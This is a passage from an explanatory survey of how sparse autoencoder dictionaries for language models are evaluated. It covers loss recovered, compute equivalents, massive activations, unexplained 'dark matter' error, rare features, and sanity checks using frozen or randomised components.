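Gao and colleagues proposed avoiding an arbitrary baseline by comparing the model running on reconstructions with ordinary language models. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. The compute equivalent is this amount as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

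Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and that there is no minimum below which it can't fall. Then

compute equivalent = (loss with reconstructions / original loss)^(−1/0.05) = (2.2 / 2.0)^(−20) ≈ 0.15

The SAE that recovered 98% of the loss has turned the model into one that a developer could have trained with 15% of the compute. The two scales grow further apart as the reconstructions get worse:

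| Loss with reconstructions | Loss recovered (baseline 12.0) | Loss recovered (baseline 7.0) | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 82% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 98% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 96% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 4.0 | 80% | 60% | 0.0001% |

Small differences in loss recovered turn into large differences in compute because each further reduction in loss costs a developer more than the last.

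The best-known use of this measure is on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead. When they substituted the reconstructions into GPT-4, its loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of the original pretraining compute. They also reported 98.2% loss recovered for the same dictionary, in a footnote "for completeness".

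The first figure, 10% for GPT-4, is a share of training compute, not the share of the model that the SAE explains. It also depends on how loss falls with compute. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the SAE in our example would have a compute equivalent of 39%. If the loss can never fall below 1.5 because text is partly unpredictable, and the part above 1.5 shrinks with an exponent of 0.15, the compute equivalent is 11%. Two models with the same loss can also make different mistakes. GPT-4 running on reconstructions may have kept abilities that a model trained on a tenth of the compute never had, and lost others that such a model would have.

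All three measures also count latents that nobody can describe. Gao and colleagues say that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. In a stricter test on GPT-2, they used an automatic method to describe each latent as a list of short token patterns with wildcards. They then ran the model with the latent's real activation strengths replaced by the strengths that the patterns predicted. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, but most of what the SAE had reconstructed was lost. Token patterns are a crude way to describe latents, so better descriptions would presumably preserve more of it.

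### One direction with most of the variance

A more specific problem with explained variance, identified in 2026, is that in many language models a few entries of the activation are enormous on a few tokens, often including the first token of a passage. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, and later layers attend heavily to the tokens that carry them, largely regardless of what the text is about.

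Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models from five families. They found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer lay along a single direction. Statisticians call the direction along which data vary most the first principal component. The unexplained share of the total variance is a weighted average of the unexplained shares along that direction and outside it:

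unexplained, total = *w* × (unexplained along the main direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained outside it)

where *w* is the main direction's share of the variance. SAEs reproduce the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *w* was 99.888%, and the SAEs left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. This gives

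0.00112 × 0.330 = 0.00037

so the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of everything outside one direction. If someone had recorded only each activation's position along the main direction and thrown the rest away, they would already have scored 99.89%. In GPT-2 the SAEs explained 99.6% of the total and missed 14% of the rest.

A score dominated by a few tokens also depends on how researchers divide the text into passages. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for the small model Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the total variance in passages of 128 tokens, 93.7% with 512 tokens and 88.1% with 2,049 tokens. The score fell because massive activations make up less of the variance in longer passages. Outside the main direction, the share of variance the SAE explained rose slightly, from 80.6% to 81.1% and then 82.2%.

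Reporting the share outside the main direction fixes most of this without retraining. Delisle and Tan also propose changing the SAE itself. They subtract each activation's component along the main direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the activation goes to the next layer. The model still receives the component, which it needs, but the SAE no longer has to reproduce it. In three models they examined more closely, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to reproduce this component on tokens with massive activations.

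In Qwen 2.5 7B, the change cut the unexplained share outside the main direction from 33% to 22%. The increase in loss from using the reconstructions, which Delisle and Tan report directly, without a baseline, also fell from 0.115 to 0.065. The gains were smaller in the other eight models for which they report these results. There, the unexplained share fell by 1% to 5% of its value, and the increase in loss fell by 1% to 11%. An SAE trained this way still needs the corrected score, because the main direction now passes through unexplained and would otherwise count towards the total.

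The corrected scores are much lower than the originals, but they aren't poor. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with a standard compression method that describes every activation by its position along the same 64 directions. That method left 34% to 74% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, while SAEs with 64 active latents, chosen separately for each token, left 12% to 32%.

The corrected score still measures variance, and a higher score doesn't always mean a lower loss. Another of their experiments rescaled the activations before training to spread their variance more evenly over all directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the resulting SAEs explained slightly less of the total variance than standard ones (99.90% against 99.96%) but much more of the variance outside the main direction (80% against 68%). The model's loss was lower with their reconstructions, so only the corrected score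 was higher for the better SAEs. In GPT-2, the same rescaling slightly improved the corrected score, but the loss went up.

The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of total variance. If one direction also dominated that model's middle layer, the explained share of the remaining variance would be lower. The GPT-4 dictionary is less affected because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before computing errors, so a token with massive activations counts no more than any other. Delisle and Tan measured the effect of this rescaling on a GPT-2 dictionary that the OpenAI group had trained in the same way. The unexplained share outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained share in the original activations and 1.03 times in the rescaled ones.

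### Newer open dictionaries

Most of the dictionaries that outsiders can test are for smaller models. Google DeepMind (2025) released the largest set, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It covers every layer of five versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to a million latents. Delisle and Tan tested twelve of these dictionaries, all for the 1-billion-parameter version. They ran the same tests on the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, and Qwen Scope (released in 2026 for Qwen3 8B). The ranges below are for explained variance on Wikipedia text.

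| Dictionaries | Active latents per token | Share of total variance | Share outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 2B and 9B) | 35–127 | 71–88% | 61–87% |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3 1B) | 20–62 | 74–95% | 64–89% |
| Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B) | 29–35 | 58–68% | 56–68% |
| OpenAI (GPT-2) | 32 | 82–85% | 82–85% |
| Qwen Scope (Qwen3 8B), largest activations excluded | 50 or 100 | 67–79% | 66–79% |

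The best result is for an early layer of Gemma 3 1B, where a dictionary of about 65,000 latents with 57 active explained 95% of the total variance and 89% of the variance outside the main direction. That is well above the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it's weak evidence of progress because a model with 1 billion parameters is easier to explain. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The rows of the table aren't directly comparable, since they differ in the model, the layers tested and the number of active latents. Llama Scope, for example, has the lowest scores but uses only about 30 latents per token.

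A small share of tokens can greatly change how much variance a dictionary explains. Qwen Scope's developers left extremely long activation vectors out of the training data but didn't state the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. One of the layer 7 dictionaries explained 76% of the variance when they excluded the longest 0.8% of activations. When they included every token, it scored −2%, slightly worse than predicting the mean.

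The higher figure fairly describes how the SAE performs on ordinary tokens, but not what happens when reconstructions replace every activation in a running model, because the model still produces the extreme activations and depends on them. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs for GPT-2 without extreme activations. When they inserted the reconstructions on every token, the loss was 5.3, compared with 4.1 for a standard SAE.

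### One layer is not the whole model

The scores for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each apply to a single point in the model. When reconstructions replace the activations halfway through, the layers before and after that point still run as usual. Even a perfect score would leave unexplained how the first half produced those activations and what the second half does with them.

A dictionary can score 100% on explained variance, loss recovered and compute equivalent while teaching us little about the model. In many models, the first activation for a token depends only on which token it is. A dictionary with one latent for each token in the vocabulary would reproduce these activations exactly, with one latent active at a time and an obvious name for each. It would score 100% on all three measures, but we would learn only which token the model had just read.

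Scores at other depths are harder to interpret, and each still applies only to the layer where it was measured. In Gemma 3 1B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents, around 60 of them active, explained 89% of the variance outside the main direction at layer 7, 75% at layer 13 and 77% at layer 22. The uncorrected scores, which include the main direction, were 95%, 89% and 83%, so by that measure the SAEs do worst at layer 22 rather than layer 13. The main direction's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M it is 5% at the start, 93% in the middle layers and 45% near the end.

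Averaging the layers' scores wouldn't give a score for the model. A feature that an early layer writes can remain in the residual stream for many layers, and the average would count it at each one. A feature that only the last layers write would count once or twice, even if the output depended on it more. We also can't combine losses measured one layer at a time, because errors add up when reconstructions replace several layers' activations at once.

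Some features may be spread across several layers, each contributing a piece, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They suspect this happens because it often makes no difference in training which layer a feature ends up in. An SAE on the residual stream can recover such a feature if all the pieces come from earlier layers, since the stream adds them together. If later layers also contribute, the SAE gets only part of the feature, but it can still score high at its own layer.

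McDougall and colleagues also say that SAEs trained on each layer separately can give an incomplete picture, and they released two kinds of dictionary that span several layers. Crosscoders describe the activations of four layers with one shared set of latents. A transcoder predicts one MLP's output from its input, and cross-layer transcoders extend this to all the model's MLPs at once. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute, because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The release includes them only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

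## What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction we worked out by hand left a squared error of 0.09. Part of that error came from the encoder, which gave the latents for legal language and the ends of sentences strengths of 2 and 1. Strengths of 1.85 and 1.11 would have reduced the error to 0.07, the lowest those two latents can reach, because what remains is at right angles to both. The remaining error might come from a rare feature that has no latent in the dictionary, such as a mention of one particular court. Or it might not consist of features at all, if the model also stores information in a form that no short sum of directions can express.

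Researchers call everything the reconstruction leaves out "dark matter". A larger dictionary could supply missing features, and a better encoder could correct errors in how strongly each feature is activated. Neither will help if the model stores information that can't be represented as a sparse sum of features.

### Rare features

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by looking for latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had evidently learned. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but when the researchers searched the dictionary of 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their search was fairly narrow. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, took the five latents most active on the last token, had Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description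 was specifically about that concept.

The missing concepts were mostly the rare ones. Templeton and colleagues ran similar searches for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance. The SAEs learned from text very similar to Sonnet's own training mixture, so it isn't clear whether a rare element lacks a latent because it hardly ever appeared in the SAE's training text or because the model never formed a feature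 for it.

Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary ten times larger reaches features roughly ten times rarer. They speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If features follow this law and an SAE learns the common ones first, the rarity of the features it reaches will grow in proportion to the size of its dictionary.

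The law also tells us how much a dictionary can miss. Suppose a model has a million features whose frequencies fall as 1/rank. The commonest *n* of them then account for a share of all occurrences equal to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ (ln *n* + 0.577) / 14.39

| Features in the dictionary | Share of the features | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
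| 10,000 | 1% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% |
| 500,000 | 50% | 95% |

If every occurrence adds about the same amount of variance, an SAE that represents only the most common 1% of features can explain 68% of the variance. Each tenfold increase in its size then adds 16 percentage points. The total of a million features is arbitrary, but a larger total widens the gap between the share of features represented and the share of occurrences they account for. With a billion features, the most common 12 million would be 1.2% of the features and 79% of the occurrences. Real features differ in strength, so these percentages are not estimates for Claude.

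### Features that may stay out of reach

Two months after Templeton and colleagues published their results, Chris Olah, a co-author, argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the dictionaries were "only scratching the surface". The largest had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about where streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million that dictionary had found. Other features might each serve to recall a single memorised passage, and these could be very numerous and very rare.

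Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope. Early telescopes showed only the brightest stars, and better ones show fainter stars, but most of what is out there may remain invisible. He thought features below a certain frequency might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough.

Templeton and colleagues say that the compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. If a feature must appear in the data a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so a hundred times more features would take 10,000 times more compute. For activations of 4,096 numbers, an SAE with 1.3 billion latents would also have over 10 trillion parameters, and it would cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues suggest dividing the dictionary among specialised parts, of which only a few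 run on each token, or using gradients to learn rare features from less data. Olah thought the critical open question was whether anyone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient. He considered this very uncertain but not impossible.

The hundredfold estimate counts the things the model knows about and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each has a feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Claude might similarly represent a coffee shop by combining a neighbourhood, a type of business and a name. If so, the SAE has missed less than the list of missing latents suggests.

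Olah acknowledges that rare features matter less because they are rare. This is true on average over ordinary text, but when a model is asked about one particular coffee shop, the missing features might be most of the explanation for its answer.

Finding the missing features would still leave other problems to solve. In the same update, Olah counted five hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks, though he was fairly optimistic because researchers could work on them in parallel. Templeton and colleagues describe several problems of this kind, including cross-layer superposition, interference weights, the number of features and circuits, and the many features they expect to be spread over several attention heads.

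### Taking the error apart

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE error vectors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. (This is Logan Smith, not Lewis Smith, who criticised the strong feature hypothesis.) By dark matter they mean all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whereas Olah meant features too rare to find. Rare features contribute little variance, so a model could have many that are too rare to find even if an SAE leaves little variance unexplained.

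"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tested 329 public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, it used 150,000 of the activations to fit a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation, and measured the map's accuracy on the rest. A linear map multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

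A linear map can detect features that the SAE has not learned. If such a feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others, projecting the activation onto it recovers the feature's contribution exactly. The map is much worse at predicting the encoder's mistakes, because these depend on which latents switch on, which is not a linear function of the activation.

Using a linear map, Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. Across dictionaries, the predictable share of the vector ranged from 15% to 72%. For the length, it was mostly between 70% and 95%, with lower values in the first and last few layers. The map predicted less of the error vector for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if the extra latents captured features that smaller dictionaries missed.

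The map did more than correct for shrinkage, which makes the reconstructions in Gemma Scope about 10% too short. If it had only done that, the predicted errors would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activations, but the typical angle between them was about 60 degrees. The researchers also could not predict the length of the error nearly as well from simpler facts, such as which token it was, how many latents were active or how long the activation was. The identity of the token worked better only in the first few layers.

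Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the sizes were far apart. On a sample of individual tokens, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the rest, which they call nonlinear error, mostly stayed the same.

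The two parts seem to differ in kind, although the evidence is modest. The researchers took a dictionary with 16,000 latents, for which the two parts of the error were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. Descriptions of latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on the linear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the language model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

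### Where the nonlinear part comes from

Engels and colleagues suggest that an SAE's error has three components:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + errors that the SAE introduces

Dense structure is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions, such as noise or a nonlinear feature. The errors the SAE introduces are mistakes in the strengths or directions of features it has already learned. On this account, the linear part of the error consists mostly of the first two components, and the nonlinear part mostly of the third.

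They tested this on artificial activations. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known latents, and ran them through the same SAE with some latents removed. They also added noise to the inputs, to imitate dense structure, and to the outputs, to imitate the SAE's own errors. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90.

The method works less well when missing features overlap with learned ones, as they should under superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two sparse features are stored in a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance. In a real model, a linear map would also miss part of the unlearned features, and Engels and colleagues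 would count that part as nonlinear error.

If unlearned features make up a share *u* of the variance and are uncorrelated with the learned ones, and both kinds are spread evenly over all dimensions, then the best linear map recovers only a share *u* of the unlearned part. The rest, *u*(1 − *u*) of the total variance, looks nonlinear although it consists entirely of ordinary features. If *u* is 20%, this is 16% of the variance. Engels and colleagues saw a similar effect when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and left some of them out. Their method found a nonlinear part where there should have been none, and it was largest when an intermediate share of the features was missing.

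This can't easily explain their main result, though. If the nonlinear part were unlearned features, it would shrink as the dictionary learned them. In our example, it would fall from 16% to 9% of the variance as *u* fell from 20% to 10%. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes.

The encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries the same and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the SAE does introduce this error, the cause is probably the latents' directions, which gradient pursuit couldn't change, or the limit on how many latents can be active.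 Curved features that a few latents can only approximate might also contribute.

### Is there a ceiling?

If the nonlinear part of the error stays constant as the dictionary grows, it limits how much variance a larger SAE can explain. For example, if an SAE explains 75% of the variance and half of the remainder is nonlinear, adding latents could raise the figure to 87.5% at most. Engels and colleagues expected a somewhat lower limit, because the curve they fitted to the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part. Some linear error would therefore remain even with a very large dictionary, perhaps because of dense structure.

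The evidence for such a ceiling comes mainly from two layers, one in each Gemma model. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although few dictionaries were available for those layers.

The ceiling also depends on sparsity. If a typical token has 100 features of similar strength, an SAE that can use only 60 latents per token will miss some of them even if its dictionary contains all 100. Engels and colleagues found less nonlinear error in the middle layers when SAEs had more active latents. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives a floor of 18% unexplained variance with 128 active latents and 15% with 1,280.

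By the same formula, an SAE would need about 3,500 times as many active latents, or over 440,000, to halve the floor to 9%. That is presumably far more than the number of entries in a GPT-4 activation, and an SAE with that many active latents could reproduce any activation exactly. The formula must therefore stop holding at some point, so we can't treat its floor as a fact about the model. Extrapolating to zero loss is no safer. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss of their SAEs fell approximately as a power of the compute they used. If that trend continued indefinitely, the loss would approach zero, which is impossible because the loss includes a penalty for every active latent.

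Below any ceiling, how quickly a larger SAE reduces the error depends on how rare the missing features are and how the SAE uses its extra latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this with two exponents. The frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/*i*^(1+α), and the error on a single feature falls as 1/*n*^β when *n* latents cover it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*, and the error falls as 1/*N*^α. In the limiting case where α is zero (Zipf's law), extra latents still go to new features, but each tenfold increase in size reduces the error by only a fixed amount, as in our table.

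The same paper suggests that an SAE may not keep adding latents indefinitely to represent a curved feature. In experiments on artificial features whose points varied in both direction and distance from the origin, SAEs stopped adding latents after about two per dimension. Features in language models presumably vary in strength in this way, which would leave more latents for features the SAE has not yet found.

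### Better designs

Changes to the SAE itself may reduce some of the remaining error. For example, Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries, and newer designs have much less of it. But Engels and colleagues tested dictionaries with those newer designs, so the nonlinear error they found remained even after that improvement.

One proposal is a dense side channel that would carry a few directions in full alongside the sparse latents. Delisle and Tan's method of passing the main direction around the SAE does this for a single direction. A wider channel would probably raise explained variance, but we would have no new labels for what it carries. Although that may be enough for replacing activations without damaging the model, for interpreting them it only moves part of the unexplained remainder from the SAE's error into the channel.

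SAE latents from just before a layer may also explain some of the error at that layer. For one dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted 6% to 10% of the total error, and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part, from SAE reconstructions of the preceding components. That would help anyone tracing a circuit, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

### A narrower domain

A dictionary of limited size should do better if it has fewer features to cover. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover general text. At the same sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance, and the models predicted text better when running on the medical SAEs'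 reconstructions than on Gemma Scope's.

A dictionary of a given size may capture more of medical text than of general text because medical text involves fewer features. Suppose that general text involves a billion features, that medical text involves a million, and that a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank in both. A dictionary of the 16,384 most common features in each would then cover 48% of feature occurrences in general text and 71% in medical text. The latents that O'Neill and colleagues list are consistent with this explanation. Their own include latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, whereas the Gemma Scope latents that they show from medical text include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

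The improvement seems to have come from features that general dictionaries had not learned. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis of Engels and colleagues and found that the medical SAEs left a smaller error and that a linear map could predict less of it. Their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires is too strong, because a linear map can fail to detect missing features that overlap with learned ones, and medicine has its own long tail of rare diseases and drugs. About 94% of the examples also came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, which covers a much narrower domain than medicine.

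Specialised dictionaries might still reach rare features with the least compute. If compute grows with the square of the number of features, training a thousand dictionaries that each cover a thousandth of the features takes, in total, a thousandth of the compute needed to train one dictionary for all of them. Many features, such as those for grammar, occur in every domain, so the real saving in compute would be smaller. Researchers would also have to choose the domains in advance, and a poor choice can leave out the behaviour they want to study. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did.

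## Whether the learned features are the model's own

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reproduce every activation perfectly and still divide it into the wrong parts. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features, and have used random numbers in place of parameters that an SAE or a language model would normally learn.

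### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths close to one. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching the number of features in the data and in each activation.

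For each feature, they looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors of length one. It is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a similarity above 0.8 as a match.

In one experiment, all 3,200 features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. These were BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch so that some activations can use more latents than others; JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. BatchTopK found 3 features. Since TopK succeeded, the activations must have contained enough information to identify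 the features. The other designs had learned different latents that added up to roughly the same activations.

In a more realistic experiment, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

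Missing the rare features matters less than these percentages suggest. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK had therefore found the features behind almost everything in its activations, while the other designs had found those behind about half. Yet their explained variance was the same, so that measure failed to distinguish them.

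High scores are possible without the true features because a large dictionary offers so many combinations. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, of the original squared length. A step-by-step search through random directions could therefore explain about 92% of the variance without using any true features. An SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents at once, so it would do worse, but it could clearly still explain 71%.

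We can't apply the recovery rates to language models, because the planted features appear independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but that isn't obvious, because 20 features crowd a 100-dimensional space. Random directions in that space have inner products of about 0.1, so the other 19 features disturb the reading of any one by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 of its strength. If 160 random directions were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the disturbance would be smaller, at 0.26.

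The researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other designs. All four designs explained at least 84% of the variance.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, researchers can't check the features, so they rely on scores that they expect good features to produce. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three handicapped versions:

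- The frozen decoder kept its random starting directions, and only the encoder could learn.
- The frozen encoder kept its random starting weights, so that chance largely determined when each latent fired. Only the thresholds and the decoder could learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the scores depended on finding the model's features, all three versions should have done much worse than ordinary SAEs.

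The interpretability score came from automated interpretation, with 100 test passages for each latent. The probing score measured how well the single most relevant latent could classify texts by properties such as sentiment or a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers changed latents on a word such as "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

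In the paper's main comparison, the frozen versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, though the probing and editing figures come from different frozen versions. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
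|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, but its latents can still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can represent much of a feature without reaching its direction. Let *u* be the latent's starting direction and *t* a feature's direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to 0.8*u* + 0.6*t*, which keeps the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with *u* and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only 0.31 with the feature. Under that limit,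 explained variance fell to 0.69, while probing and editing held up fairly well, at 0.64 and 0.68.

The interpretability result has a similar weakness. The score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the researchers trained the encoder without restriction in both versions with a restricted decoder. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

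The editing score is also hard to interpret on its own, because it averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the ordinary SAE. Layer 12 of Gemma is a better test, since both the ordinary and the soft-frozen SAEs scored well above 0.5 there.

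Ordinary SAEs usually outperformed frozen versions. Over three training runs each, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better on probing or editing in 41 of 60. But many of the gaps were small. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, but it also limits what they can say about TopK. Because frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on real activations, they conclude that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial setup. But if the scores can't distinguish SAEs that recovered the features from SAEs that didn't, they can't show that TopK failed on real activations.

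### Latents from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on both the original and randomised models. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar explained variance and interpretability scores. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the interpretability score fell almost to chance.

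A random network can pass on structure that it never learned. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of two directions:

*x* = *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂*

Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = *z₁*(*Wd₁*) + *z₂*(*Wd₂*)

which is again a sum of two directions, with the same strengths. An SAE may find these directions, and a person may be able to name them, because they reflect patterns in the text. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which of these effects explains the results in full transformers.

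The scores did not capture one difference between the latents. In the randomised models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and randomised models was also wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained transformer than from a randomised one.

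SAEs may find meaningful features in a random network unusually easily when the data is language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The difference may arise because a rare word is already a sparse feature of the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a game.

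We could instead ask what the latents do. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) define a latent's meaning by its place in the chain of causes between prompt and output. Such chains also exist in an untrained Pythia-70M, where certain sentences activate certain latents, which make certain tokens more likely. But Solinsky and Pakhomov call these latents meaningless, because a person can find no pattern in the relationships. This is a definition of "meaningless", not a measurement, but it takes into account a latent's effect on the output, which an accurate description of when the latent fires would miss.

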